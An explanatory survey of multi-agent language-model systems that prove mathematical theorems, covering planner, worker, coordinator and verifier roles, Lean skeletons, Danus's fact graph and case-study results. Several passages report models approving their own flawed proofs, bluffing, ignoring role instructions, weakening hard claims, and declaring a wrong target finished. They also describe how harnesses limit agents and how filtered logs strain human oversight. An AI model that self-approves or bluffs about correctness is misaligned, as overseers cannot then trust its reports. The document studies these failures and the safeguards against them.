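# Teams of language models that solve mathematics: how they divide the work, how they fail and how they are checked

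## What a multi-agent mathematics system is and why the work is divided

A multi-agent mathematics system is a program that has several language models work on one mathematical problem and gives them different jobs. One model breaks the problem into smaller claims, others try to prove those claims, and others look for mistakes in the attempts. Systems have ranged in size from two agents to thousands running at once. They have worked on problems ranging from competition questions with known answers to conjectures that had been open for decades.

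The basic component is the language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. To write a proof, a computer runs the function, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats this many thousands of times. The text available to the model at any moment is its context, which includes the question, the instructions, any documents and whatever the model has written so far. The model works only from this context, which has a limited length, and from what training has left in its parameters.

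A language model on its own only produces text. To search the literature or run a calculation, it needs a surrounding program, called the harness. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, such as one for a literature search, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the model's context and lets the model continue. A model running in this loop is an agent. When there are several agents, the harness also controls when each one runs and what information and tools it gets. Two agents are often the same model with different instructions and different text in their contexts.

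These systems write two kinds of proof. An informal proof, the kind that journals print, is written in prose and formulas, and a reader has to judge whether it is correct. A formal proof is written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. In Lean, the formal language that comes up most often below, definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone who trusts the kernel can accept the proof without trusting its author, provided the code states the intended theorem.

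### Four roles

Designers name the agents differently (decomposer, sketcher, main agent, orchestrator, referee), but the same four roles recur. The table draws on the designs in *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

| Role | Receives | Produces | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The problem, background material, reasons why earlier plans failed | A list of smaller claims and which claim uses which | Write the proof itself |
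| Coordinator | Workers' logs, shared notes, the claims accepted so far | Assignments, changes of direction, reports for the user | Add a claim to the accepted ones, or rule on correctness |
| Worker | One assigned claim, shared notes, any accepted claims it looks up | A statement with a proof, or a counterexample | Accept its own proof |
| Verifier | The submitted statement and proof, and the claims that the proof cites | A verdict, with a list of errors and gaps | Submit claims of its own, or keep anything from earlier checks |

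Not every system has all four. In Danus, for instance, one agent both plans and coordinates.

The last column matters because models do not always follow instructions, so telling a worker not to approve its own work may not stop it. Danus gives its coordinator no command for submitting a claim, so the coordinator cannot add an unchecked lemma to the shared record, even if it announces one in its text. In the system built by Cao and colleagues, each agent can write only in its own directory, and only the coordinator can change the ledger that records which tasks are finished. An agent that describes its task as complete therefore does not change the ledger.

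### Why divide the work

The plainest reason to divide the work is length. According to the news article *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model for hard reasoning problems, can take in up to a million tokens and produce up to 65,000. A proof of several hundred pages does not fit into one such answer. A model may also accept a long text and still make poor use of it. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, give this as one reason why their system shows each model call only a selection of the stored material. They most want to prevent the failure that comes from poor record-keeping over many rounds, when an agent loses track of what is still open, what depends on it and what it has already tried. The resulting proof reads as finished and each passage is convincing, but a key lemma has no proof or nobody has checked an assumption.

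Dividing the work helps in mathematics because a lemma can be used without rereading its proof. Liu and colleagues report that agents reason most reliably over a short context that holds only relevant material. A worker proving one claim can load the statements it needs and leave their proofs in storage. An agent that keeps the whole argument in a single document must reread all of it in every round.

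A lone agent also tends to pursue one idea at a time. Several agents can try to prove a lemma, look for a counterexample to it and work through a small special case at the same time. This helps more in research than in competitions, because competition problems are known to have solutions, while a conjecture may be false and an agent can waste days trying to prove it. But adding agents does not guarantee more progress. Liu and colleagues warn that badly managed shared notes can spread one agent's mistake to all the others.

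Checking needs to be separate for a different reason. Models are lenient towards their own arguments. An and colleagues found that when a model writes and checks a proof in a single session, it tends to accept what it wrote, errors included. At Google DeepMind, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that when they separated a model's answer from the reasoning behind it and added well-chosen instructions, the model recognised flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may reward guessing and bluffing, or that the mere presence of a long trail of reasoning in the context may make a wrong answer look more probable.

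*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a similar leniency across 10 leading models, though it tested tasks such as approving code, not proofs. The effect was strongest when a model rated something it had just produced, and much weaker or absent when it rated the work of other models or people.

The usual remedy imitates a journal's peer review. In Rethlas, a system that Liu describes in detail, the proving agent keeps its notes from round to round, since a record of failed attempts is useful to it. Each verifier starts with an empty context and receives only the draft and its references. This probably removes much of the leniency, but it doesn't remove blind spots that the model has in every context. An and colleagues tried separate calls to the same model early in their project, and the verifier still accepted too many wrong proofs because it shared the prover's habits of reasoning.

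Another reason to use different models is that they are good at different things. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), a project on equations from plasma physics, Gemini wrote the informal proof and Claude turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The mathematician in charge found Gemini of little use after that, which suggests that the benefit came from matching each model to a job rather than from having a second opinion.

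There is less evidence for mixing models than for the other reasons to divide the work, and some results count against it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues in *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) swapped a mixture of models into their own system for competition problems, and the results got worse every time. They attribute their gains to how the agents work together. Mixing may help where two jobs differ as much as writing prose and writing code, and hurt where agents have to follow each other's reasoning step by step.

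### Origins

Researchers have divided mathematical work among model calls since at least 2022, before present-day agents existed. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) had a model break a problem into easier ones and solve them in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. On a toy task, joining the last letters of twelve words, accuracy rose to 74.0%, from 31.8% when the model wrote out its reasoning from scratch for each list. The method did not check intermediate answers, so a wrong one went into the next prompt. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) ended with a strict check. A person or a model drafted an informal proof, a model turned the draft into a formal outline with gaps, and an existing automated prover tried to fill the gaps in Isabelle, a formal language comparable to Lean.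 On a test set of 244 competition problems, the prover alone solved 20.9%, compared with 39.3% using outlines from human drafts and 38.9% using outlines from a model's drafts. This method already had the parts of a modern system: a plan, work on separate pieces, and a check.

### From one loop to thousands of agents

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which Feng and colleagues built on Gemini Deep Think, is the clearest example of the simplest arrangement, a single loop of writing and checking. Its three agents are a generator that writes a candidate solution, a verifier that looks for flaws in it, and a reviser that makes minor fixes. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) describe the loop in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*. If the verifier finds the solution correct, it becomes the final output. If the solution needs minor fixes, the reviser makes them and returns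 it to the verifier. If it has a critical flaw, the generator starts again. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. If it reaches the limit, the system can return no solution.

Feng and colleagues consider Aletheia's ability to give no answer one of its main strengths, because it saves experts from reading hopeless attempts. The system answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems and scored 96% on those 29. It answered fewer than 60% of doctoral-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct.

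Aletheia did much worse on open problems. In December 2025 the team ran it on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database then listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions, and human graders reached a definite judgement on 200. Of these, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 relied on a reading that made the problem empty, and often trivial. The underlying model was weaker than the one in the other tests, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, more than two thirds of the gradable solutions from the loop were wrong, and experts had to identify which ones.

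A single loop handles the whole proof as one object, while the next arrangement splits the process into specialised roles, with fixed rules for what passes between them. In QED, for example, a planner lays out the claims before a prover starts writing. The system of Wu and colleagues also divides the roles, but works through a solution step by step. A reasoner proposes a step and a verifier returns one of four verdicts: accept it, challenge it with specific objections, go back to an earlier step, or give up the current plan. The harness may reset these two agents, but a third, the meta-strategist, keeps its memory for the entire problem, so it can detect when they are about to repeat a failed strategy. An ordinary Python program, with no language model in it, controls which agent acts next.

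Cao and colleagues use a pipeline that produces formal proofs. A sketcher agent receives one file with the problem and some background, and returns a file of lemmas. The coordinator then starts the next agent and gives it only the file it needs, without inspecting the contents. The agents do not talk to each other. Another part of the system translates the finished informal proof into Lean, and Lean's own software checks it.

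In a pipeline, adding agents mostly means adding roles. The largest systems also add workers, which need a coordinator to keep them from interfering with one another. Danus runs three to nine workers at a time on one problem. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, presents a workbench with two layers of coordinators. The user agrees on a research question and a set of goals with a project coordinator. This agent opens parallel lines of work, and each line has its own coordinator, which can call on further agents for literature searches, programming or proofs.

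In one worked example, the user wants an upper bound on the area of the largest "sofa" that can get around both left-hand and right-hand corners in a corridor. One line of work is to collect the known methods. Another is to design a computer search, prove that it would give a valid bound, and write the code. A third is to run the code on many machines, which cannot begin until the second is finished. At the largest scale, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time on OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

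### The problem of oversight

By default, a user of the AI co-mathematician interacts with the project coordinator, which filters out most of what the agents below it write. The user can ask to see any of it. Zheng and colleagues chose this to keep the work manageable, and some such filtering seems hard to avoid, since OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages in reaching the Navier–Stokes result, far more than anyone would read.

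The mathematician usually receives a finished proof and perhaps some progress reports. In one Danus run on a combinatorics problem, the workers produced 3,157 claims that passed the verifier, and the main theorem depends on 499 of them. The other 2,658 helped steer the search, and errors in them would not affect the theorem. An error in any of the 499 could invalidate its proof, and each of these claims was accepted after a language model read its proof and found no fault. *Turing Agent* (2026), a paper on formal verification by agents, distinguishes this kind of review from formal proof checking in its discussion of earlier systems.

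Mathematicians have always relied on results they have not checked themselves, and a referee rarely reworks every theorem that a paper cites. But a cited theorem normally has a named author who answers for it, and often other readers have used it and would have noticed an error. A lemma from the middle of a Danus run may have had no human reader. Someone could check all 499 proofs by hand, and perhaps should for an important theorem, but that is slow work for an expert. Liu considers verification the step that takes the most work, because these systems can write papers much faster than people can referee them.

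## How a planner breaks a problem into parts

A planner breaks a theorem into smaller claims, called subgoals, for workers to prove. The plan, or decomposition, consists of the subgoals and a final argument, the join, that derives the theorem from them. Every subgoal must be true, and together they must imply the theorem. If they don't imply it, the proof fails even if every subgoal is proved.

For any positive whole number n, n⁵ − n is divisible by 6, because it equals (n − 1) · n · (n + 1) · (n² + 1), and three consecutive numbers always include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number. It is also divisible by 10, because n⁵ ends in the same digit as n. A planner might give each claim to a different worker and conclude that n⁵ − n is divisible by 6 × 10 = 60. Both workers would succeed, and a verifier that read their proofs separately would find no error. But the conclusion is false,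 because 2⁵ − 2 = 30, which is not divisible by 60. Multiplying divisors is only safe when they have no common factor, and 6 and 10 share the factor 2. A plan that proves divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 separately correctly gives 30.

The other obligation can fail too. A planner that wanted 60 might choose the parts 4 and 15. These have no common factor, so the join is sound, but n⁵ − n is not always divisible by 4 (n = 2 is again a counterexample). The worker assigned that part could look for a proof indefinitely, because failing to prove a false claim can look much like failing to prove a hard one. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, in a system for competition questions that ask for a value. One model works out the answer in prose, and another must prove it in Lean. When the first model gets the answer wrong, the second often receives a statement that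 nobody could prove.

A plan can also meet both obligations and still be useless, for example if its only subgoal is the original problem, "n⁵ − n is divisible by 30". The parts have to be easier than the whole, and there is no sure way to tell in advance whether they are.

### How much a good split saves

Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prover Agent*, give a simple model of why splitting a proof helps. Suppose a proof needs m steps and a language model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability pᵐ, so the number of attempts needed grows like 1/pᵐ. Splitting the proof into lemmas of at most s steps, and keeping each lemma once a checker accepts it, reduces this growth to 1/pˢ. With p = 1/2 and twelve steps, the whole proof takes 4,096 attempts on average. Four lemmas of three steps take 8 attempts each,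 or 32 in total, plus the work of joining them. Under these assumptions, lemmas of equal size work best, and splitting helps most reliably when p is small, as it is on hard problems.

Real steps are not independent, since a model that misunderstands one idea will probably get several steps wrong. The calculation also holds only if somebody has found a valid split and the checker can recognise a correct lemma, and splitting can do harm without a good checker.

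In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a pair of older models. GPT-4.1 wrote the plans and the smaller GPT-4o-mini carried out the steps. The pair solved 21.4% of olympiad problems and 57.2% of primary-school word problems, while GPT-4o-mini alone solved 25.0% and 90.0%. To explain why a stronger model's plans made the results worse, Xu and colleagues point to misread tasks and poor handoffs, where one agent's output is not what the next one needs.

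Their remedy is to have the planner write a test along with each step, as a short Python program or an instruction to a verifier. By default, a step that fails is tried up to three times before the planner writes a new plan. One of their examples contains a false join much like the one with 60. The problem gives an equation in x with an adjustable number a, and asks for a value of x that is never a solution, whatever a is. The agents followed a plan to solve the equation for a, which gives a fraction, and find where the denominator is zero. They found x = 2 and x = −2, and concluded that both values answer the question. But at x = −2 the numerator is also zero, and the equation holds for every a. The planner's test caught the mistake by substituting both values into the original equation.

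With such tests and replanning, and GPT-4.1 as planner, the system solved 41.2% of the olympiad problems. This was about the same as the 40.8% that GPT-4.1 solved alone, though a cheaper model did most of the steps. The benefit was clearer with o3, a stronger reasoning model, as planner. The system then solved 68.4%, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. The tests also missed many errors. In the GPT-4.1 version, wrong results passed them on 55.4% of the olympiad problems.

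### Holding on to a plan

Getting a model to stick to its plan is also difficult in research proofs. An and colleagues noticed that models usually form a plan before they start writing, but switch to a different strategy at the first hard step. After several rounds, a model has begun many approaches and finished none. It does not distinguish a good plan carried out with a mistake from a plan that cannot work.

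In QED's decomposition mode, a planner called the "decomposer" makes this choice instead of the agent that writes the proof. It first produces a dependency graph, in which arrows show which claims use which others and no claim depends on itself, even indirectly. In the example above, the theorem depends on the claims about 2, 3 and 5, which do not depend on one another. Each claim has to be an exact mathematical statement. "Show that the function grows slowly" is too vague for anyone to tell whether an argument has proved it, so the planner has to write down a definite bound.

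The planner also gives each claim a level of difficulty and marks the newest and hardest parts of the argument as key steps. It lists the published results that the plan relies on and must critique its own plan. In QED, a single prover then writes the complete proof from the plan.

Next, verifier agents check the proof, including whether it follows the plan. If they reject it, another agent, the regulator, studies the objections and picks one of three responses:

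- **Revise the proof.** The plan is sound and the mistakes are in its execution. The prover tries again with the same plan, the rejected proof and the verifiers' comments.
- **Revise the plan.** The plan has a gap, such as a missing claim. The planner repairs it and the prover writes a new proof.
- **Start a new plan.** The approach itself is wrong. The planner begins again, with the earlier plans and the reasons for their failure in front of it.

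Each response has a limit, which the user can change. An and colleagues give the example of three proofs for each version of a plan, two versions of each plan and three plans in all, which allows up to 18 complete proofs before the system gives up.

Of the 13 decomposition runs behind the successful projects, ten kept their first plan, though two of those revised it. Three runs succeeded with the first proof they wrote, and none needed more than six proofs. Because all these runs succeeded, they don't show how often the regulator kept working on a hopeless plan or abandoned one that would have worked.

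An and colleagues tested the value of planning on two probability problems about a walker who moves at random through a network, switching lamps on and off. In the first, the network is an infinite tree, and the task is to find how fast the chance of being back at the start, with every lamp in its original state, shrinks over time. In the second, the network is a line, and the task is to find how quickly two such walks that start two steps apart become hard to tell apart statistically. Each answer requires matching upper and lower bounds.

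Without decomposition, QED solved neither problem. The prover kept changing strategy, and its manuscripts never exceeded 10 pages. With decomposition, QED wrote proofs of 20 and 15 pages, which cost about $1,000 and $200 respectively. An expert accepted both. In a related test, the researchers dropped the rule that the prover must mark its key steps and give them in full detail. The prover then worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound.

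Two cases are very little evidence. An and colleagues chose these problems partly because QED had already solved them, so the full system could not do worse in the comparison. They acknowledge that page counts are also a weak measure, although here the extra pages contained the missing upper bounds. Some research problems do not need a separate plan. QED's simpler mode, a loop of writing and checking, solved a project on the mathematics of waves for about $50. The results fit the explanation that planning helps with long arguments whose middle steps are hard, but they do not show how often it helps.

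### Deciding when a problem is ready to be split

QED's planner has to commit to exact claims after little more than a survey of the literature. If the strategy is still vague at that point, the claims may be precise but useless. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that splits the problem only after a strategy has survived some criticism.

In the first stage, agents look only for strategies. The benchmark runs begin with 32 proposals, and other agents criticize each one. Further agents then read random samples of five proposals and their criticisms, and write new, combined proposals until one is left. The final proposal lists a main route, at most two alternatives, the first serious obstacle and every unresolved doubt.

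A separate agent, the readiness gate, then decides whether to split the problem. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or improve the strategy. A strategy passes if it meets these conditions:

- The central idea or reduction has stopped changing.
- The unproved claims are precise enough to hand to separate sections of the proof.
- No missing link is likely to change the target or the structure of the argument.

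A central lemma may still be unproved and difficult at this stage, but the planner must have its exact statement, its role in the argument and a believable way to prove or test it.

A strategy can also pass the gate with a list of obligations, if these are minor. An obligation is minor when it has a clear path to a proof and can get its own section. It is major when settling it might change the route or the target, or when nobody can see how to settle it. In the divisibility example, "we still have to prove divisibility by 5" would be minor, and "we don't know yet whether the answer is 30 or 60" would be major. A major obligation sends the strategy back for more exploration, which can take a long time. Colosseum went through 15 rounds of exploration, without internet access, before it produced a 22-page draft on a famous problem about points in the plane at distance one. OpenAI's model had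 already settled that problem.

After the gate, a planner writes a proof skeleton, a document with a title, a summary and one section for each subproblem. Each section has a short outline and a placeholder for the proof. An accompanying dependency graph shows which sections rely on others. Agents can start a section once the sections it relies on are finished, and can work on independent sections in parallel.

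A reviewer compares each finished section with its assigned subproblem and with the earlier material it uses. If the section falls short, agents attempt the subproblem again using the failed version and the review, while the rest of the document stays unchanged. Once the reviewer accepts a section, its text replaces the placeholder and later sections can use it. When every placeholder has been replaced, verifiers read the document from start to finish, because sections that look right separately may not fit together. If they reject it, the system either repairs sections and the outline or returns to exploration.

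The local retry saves a lot of work on a long proof. QED's prover rewrites the complete proof each time, whereas Colosseum rewrites only the section that failed. Lin and colleagues used the skeleton to draft proofs of 46 and 75 pages for a problem of Donald Knuth's about routes through a three-dimensional grid. Both drafts are far longer than what a model usually writes in one response.

But a retry cannot help when the planner has divided the problem badly. A subproblem may combine several claims, or depend on a result that the plan never isolated, and then the same task will fail each time. Lin and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest letting the system redraw a few neighbouring sections between retries. For now, the outline can change only after verifiers have rejected the assembled proof. They tested the system only as a whole, so how much the gate contributes is unknown. There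 is good reason to have one, because an error in the strategy wastes more work with every section that agents build on it.

### Plans that a computer can check

In a prose proof, a model usually judges the join after agents have written all the parts. A plan in Lean reverses the order. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing the word "sorry" in place of an argument. It then gives a warning but carries on checking the rest. A planner can therefore write a skeleton in which every subgoal is a gap and only the join is complete. For the divisibility example it could look like this:

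```lean
theorem thirty (n : ℤ) : 30 ∣ n^5 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n^5 - n := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n^5 - n := by sorry
  have h5 : 5 ∣ n^5 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

Each line that begins with "have" states a subgoal. The last line calls a procedure for simple arithmetic, which has to derive divisibility by 30 from the three claims above it. If the goal were divisibility by 60 and the subgoals were divisibility by 6 and by 10, the procedure would fail, which would expose the planner's mistake before any worker started on a part.

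The check covers only one of the two obligations. A skeleton that derived 60 from the parts 4 and 15 would pass even though the claim about 4 is false, because its proof is left as a gap. Finding the error would require trying to fill the gap or refute the claim.

*Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) presents a system built around such skeletons. The system first tries to prove the theorem directly, and starts to plan only when those attempts run out. An agent looks up known theorems that might help, and GPT-5 writes a skeleton. If Lean finds an error, GPT-5 gets the error message and corrects the skeleton, up to six times by default. If the skeleton still fails, the system backtracks to a larger claim higher up in the plan and splits it differently. When Lean accepts the skeleton, each gap becomes a separate theorem, which the system tries to prove directly and splits again if necessary, down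 to 20 levels. At the end, a program inserts the finished proofs into the skeleton.

One of Davis's examples shows how a skeleton can pass this check without containing much of a plan. The theorem states that there is always a prime number larger than n. Euclid's proof multiplies all the primes up to n and adds 1. Any prime factor of the result must be larger than n. GPT-5 divided this into five subgoals. The first two are the same trivial statement, that the product exists. The next two contain the real argument. The fifth is the theorem, word for word, and the join only cites it. Lean has to accept such a join, and would do so even if the other four subgoals were irrelevant.

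The example is harmless, because a worker that may use the third and fourth claims can prove the fifth in a few lines. But the planner has left the work of combining the parts as another gap, instead of doing it in the join, where Lean would have checked it at once. Davis instructs the model to write lemmas that are simpler than the theorem but not trivial, and Lean cannot enforce that. A program could at least compare each subgoal with the theorem and reject an exact copy.

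*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, a system in which a general-purpose model, the planner, writes a list of subgoals in Lean. Several copies of a specialised prover then work on the first subgoal, each searching for a sequence of Lean commands that proves it. When one succeeds, the subgoal becomes a known fact that later proofs can use, and the provers move to the next one. If they get stuck, the planner can revise the list based on what they have already proved.

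When an agent revises a plan, it may weaken a claim that it cannot prove. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project that aims to translate large parts of the mathematical literature into Lean, guards against this by forbidding its agents to change the statement being proved. They may still split the proof into any number of pieces.

### Planning without knowing the whole route

To write a skeleton, the planner must see the route to the theorem from the start. Baba and colleagues remove this requirement. When their system fails to prove a theorem directly, a model proposes three lemmas that might be useful, such as special cases or simple consequences of the assumptions, whether or not they would appear in the final proof. For instance, to prove that n² + an is even for every odd number a, it might help to look first at n² + n and n² + 3n. Provers try to prove the lemmas in Lean, and the system then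 attempts the theorem again with the proved lemmas available.

In one problem that the system had failed to solve directly, a lemma covered the case n = 3. With this lemma in its context, the model soon settled on induction (proving a first case, then showing that each case implies the next) and completed the proof. Without the lemmas, its best attempt also reached induction eventually, but did not work out the details. The lemma was a clue to the strategy, not part of the proof, so the two obligations do not apply to it in the same way, and it can be dropped if it turns out to be false or irrelevant.

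The table shows the measured gains from subgoals and lemmas in the three Lean systems. The miniF2F test has 244 school and olympiad problems, and PutnamBench has harder problems from a competition for university students.

| System | Date | Test | Without subgoals or lemmas | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2 | September 2025 | miniF2F | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Gödel's Poetry | December 2025 | miniF2F | 90.4% | Higher, but not fully measured |
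| Prover Agent | June 2025, revised February 2026 | miniF2F | 86.9% (100 attempts) | 88.1% (260 attempts) |
| Prover Agent | June 2025, revised February 2026 | PutnamBench | 20 of 659 (40 attempts) | 25 of 659 (110 attempts) |

The gain for BFS-Prover-V2 is the largest, but its planner adds a second model, so some of the improvement may come from the mathematical knowledge that model adds rather than from dividing the problem into parts. Davis reports that Hilbert, another system that splits theorems recursively, reached 99.2% on miniF2F, so that test can show little further gain from better planning.

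Prover Agent's rise on miniF2F amounts to three problems and took more than twice as many attempts. More attempts alone might have found some of those proofs. Baba and colleagues' experiments partly address this. Plain repetition stopped producing new proofs after about 80 attempts. Correcting failed proofs with Lean's error messages raised the score further until it levelled off again, and the lemmas then added a few more problems.

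## How many workers build one proof

Once a planner has split a theorem into parts, several workers can start at the same time. They need a way to use one another's results, and a shared document works badly for this. Rethlas, the system with a single proving agent, keeps its whole argument in one text file of lemmas. Liu points out that two agents cannot safely edit such a file at once, because one might rewrite a lemma while the other is still using the old wording.

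Unchecked claims cause more damage. Suppose three workers study n⁵ − n and share notes. The first tries n = 1, 3 and 5, gets 0, 240 and 3,120, and writes down that n⁵ − n is always divisible by 4. The second has proved divisibility by 15 and combines the two claims into divisibility by 60. The third uses that result in further work. Trying n = 2, which gives 30, would expose the mistake, but the workers now treat the claim as settled and have no reason to test it.

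Cao and colleagues keep agents apart. A result leaves the directory of the agent that produced it only after it passes the system's checks and the coordinator approves it, and agents that start later cannot alter it. This limits the spread of mistakes, but workers see little of each other's unfinished work. Danus lets its workers share much more, and keeps what the verifier has accepted strictly separate from everything else.

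### Danus's fact graph

The centre of Danus is a dependency graph called the fact graph. Each "fact" is a statement together with a proof that the verifier, itself a language model, has accepted, and arrows show which facts a proof uses. Liu and colleagues describe how the graph grows:

1. The coordinator reads the problem, makes a plan and gives each worker a direction. Some workers try to prove the statement while others try to refute it.
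2. A worker takes on one small claim, such as a lemma, a counterexample or a simple special case. It searches the graph for facts that might help and reads their statements, opening a proof only when it needs the technique.
3. The worker submits its claim with a proof and the identifiers of all the facts that the proof uses.
4. A fresh copy of the verifier judges the submission. If it finds an error, the worker revises the proof and submits it again.
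5. When the verifier accepts the proof, Danus adds the claim to the graph, and every worker can use it from then on.
6. Every one to two hours the coordinator reads the workers' logs and the graph, sums up where the search stands and gives out new directions.

The run has no preset number of rounds and ends when the coordinator confirms that the original statement, or its refutation, has become a fact.

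This arrangement avoids the trouble with the shared document because workers add facts and never edit each other's. It also keeps each worker's context short.

The arrows are most useful when a fact turns out to be wrong, because Danus then uses them to remove that fact and every fact that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In the example above, removing the claim about 4 would also remove the claim about 60 and whatever the third worker had built on it, while divisibility by 15 would stay. The rule sometimes removes true statements. If another worker had deduced from the claim about 4 that n⁵ − n is even, that fact would also be removed, and a worker would have to prove it another way. But for a long argument, removing facts this way takes much less work than rereading everything to find what the error affected.

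Liu and colleagues needed this procedure once in their six case studies. In a run about singularities (points where a curve or surface is not smooth), one step of Danus's argument used a wrong definition of "nilpotent" from a published paper. After human experts noticed the error in the finished manuscript, Danus discarded 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof from the remaining 687. The graph made the repair easier, but it had not helped anyone find the error. The verifier treats cited publications as correct.

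### Memory for plans and failures

Workers mostly produce things other than proved claims, and much of this material is worth keeping. Danus stores plans, promising directions, examples, counterexamples and dead ends in a separate global memory that the coordinator and all workers can read and write. These entries don't count as proved results, so a worker that wants to build on one must first prove it and have the verifier accept it. Each worker also keeps a private log, mainly for later analysis.

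The global memory saves workers from repeating each other's failures. It can also safely hold advice that may be wrong. The coordinator can consult GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger and more expensive model, at most once an hour, and the replies go into this memory. A worker loses some time on a bad suggestion, which is then recorded as a dead end. Even if only one suggestion in ten is good, the workers can still turn that one into facts.

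How a system stores such material seems to matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues tested this with RMA, which improves a single proof over many rounds. RMA keeps each open gap, earlier attempt and literature note as a separate record and retrieves the relevant ones for each task. The researchers compared it with a version that used summaries instead of records but had the same model, prompts, tools and limit of $100 per problem. Mathematicians judged both versions' proofs of 30 research problems without knowing which version had written them. They passed 25 from the version with records and 16 from the version with summaries.

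That difference could be partly luck, since it only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cruder changes had even larger effects. Full RMA averaged 8.5 on a score that a language model assigned. The average fell to 4.8 when the system kept only the previous round in memory and to 2.6 when it kept nothing. It fell to 3.4 when each agent received the entire store at once, but that change also made every request longer, so irrelevant material may not be the only cause.

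### Why the coordinator adds no mathematics

Danus's coordinator decides which lines of attack to pursue and when to drop them, but it leaves the detailed derivations to the workers. One reason is that its assignments and summaries reach every worker, so an unchecked lemma from the coordinator would spread further than one from a worker. The coordinator also decides when the problem is solved, so if it could add facts to the graph itself, it could end the run based only on its own argument.

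Liu and colleagues also assigned roles according to the models' strengths. They tried several combinations of model and harness as coordinator and chose Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, a programming tool, because it was best at reading large numbers of logs. They found GPT-5.5 stronger at mathematics and used it for the workers and the verifier. Half the workers run at a lower reasoning-effort setting, which yields shallower conclusions but adds variety.

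The coordinator doesn't prove anything, but it still has to make mathematical judgements. The hardest is deciding, when it writes a summary for GPT-5.5 Pro, whether to label a stalled direction as a failure of the method or as evidence against the statement. For example, if an induction proof that n⁵ − n is always divisible by 4 fails, the claim might still be true and another method might work. But if a worker finds that n = 2 gives 30, the claim is false. A wrong label could keep workers busy on a false claim or make them give up on a true one.

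### The matroid run

The largest of the six case studies concerned matroids. A matroid records which subsets of a finite set are independent, as linear algebra does for sets of vectors. Some matroids come from vectors, and these have associated smooth spaces. Every smooth space has a tangent bundle, which collects the possible directions of movement at each point. The task was to construct an algebraic counterpart of the tangent bundle for all matroids, including those that don't come from vectors, and to prove that it has three expected properties.

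Seven workers spent about five days on it in June 2026, with about 50 hours of active running time. The coordinator consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times. The final graph held 3,157 facts and 8,616 dependencies, so a typical proof cited two or three earlier facts. The longest chains were 54 facts deep. The global memory held 636 proof attempts, 533 plans, 496 obstacles, 151 counterexamples and 25 dead ends.

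*Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications* (Cheng and Liu, 2026), the paper that came out of the run, reports that 664 of the 3,157 facts support the theorem. Liu's later notes give 499. The larger figure includes the paper's complete proof of a weaker version of the theorem, which may explain the difference. On either count, the theorem depends heavily on the verifier. If each of 664 claims independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be almost one half.

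The other 2,493 facts fall into these groups:

| Unused facts | Number | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Trial computations | 849 | Small cases and routine tools, such as checks on particular families of matroids |
| Replaced routes | 587 | Other attempts at the stronger version of the theorem |
| Conditional results | 562 | Statements of the form "if A holds, then B follows" that the final proof did not need |
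| Alternative proofs | 229 | Second derivations of the same results, which served as cross-checks |
| Restated literature | 178 | Published results rewritten in the project's notation |
| Other | 88 | Fragments outside these groups |

The coordinator counted the used and unused facts, and a model probably sorted them into groups too, so the exact numbers may be inaccurate, but the overall picture is believable. Few of these facts were mistakes. A mathematician's notebooks would also contain small examples and abandoned routes, but normally not a written proof for each entry.

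The 587 replaced routes come from a run that first pursued the wrong target. The problem called for an object with whole-number coefficients, but the prompt used the same symbol for a version that allows fractions. Danus built the version with fractions, wrote it up and declared the task finished. The rule for ending a run had worked as designed, because that target had become a fact. When the human authors pointed out the difference, Danus resumed work and built the whole-number version too.

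The share of useful facts varies a lot between runs. On a question about how fast a certain sequence of numbers grows, five workers needed about 90 minutes, and 37 of their 100 facts support the theorem. In the run about singularities, only about ten of 687 facts do. A low share is a poor measure of waste, because it can mean that the workers searched widely before they found a short proof.

Adding workers does not help when a proof needs an idea that none of them proposes. In a problem about foliations (ways of slicing a geometric space into layers), Danus split the question into five classes on its own and solved the three that the human experts considered harder. It stalled on the other two until an expert suggested a suitable tool. Liu and colleagues report that in such cases more workers and longer runs only produce more shallow conclusions.

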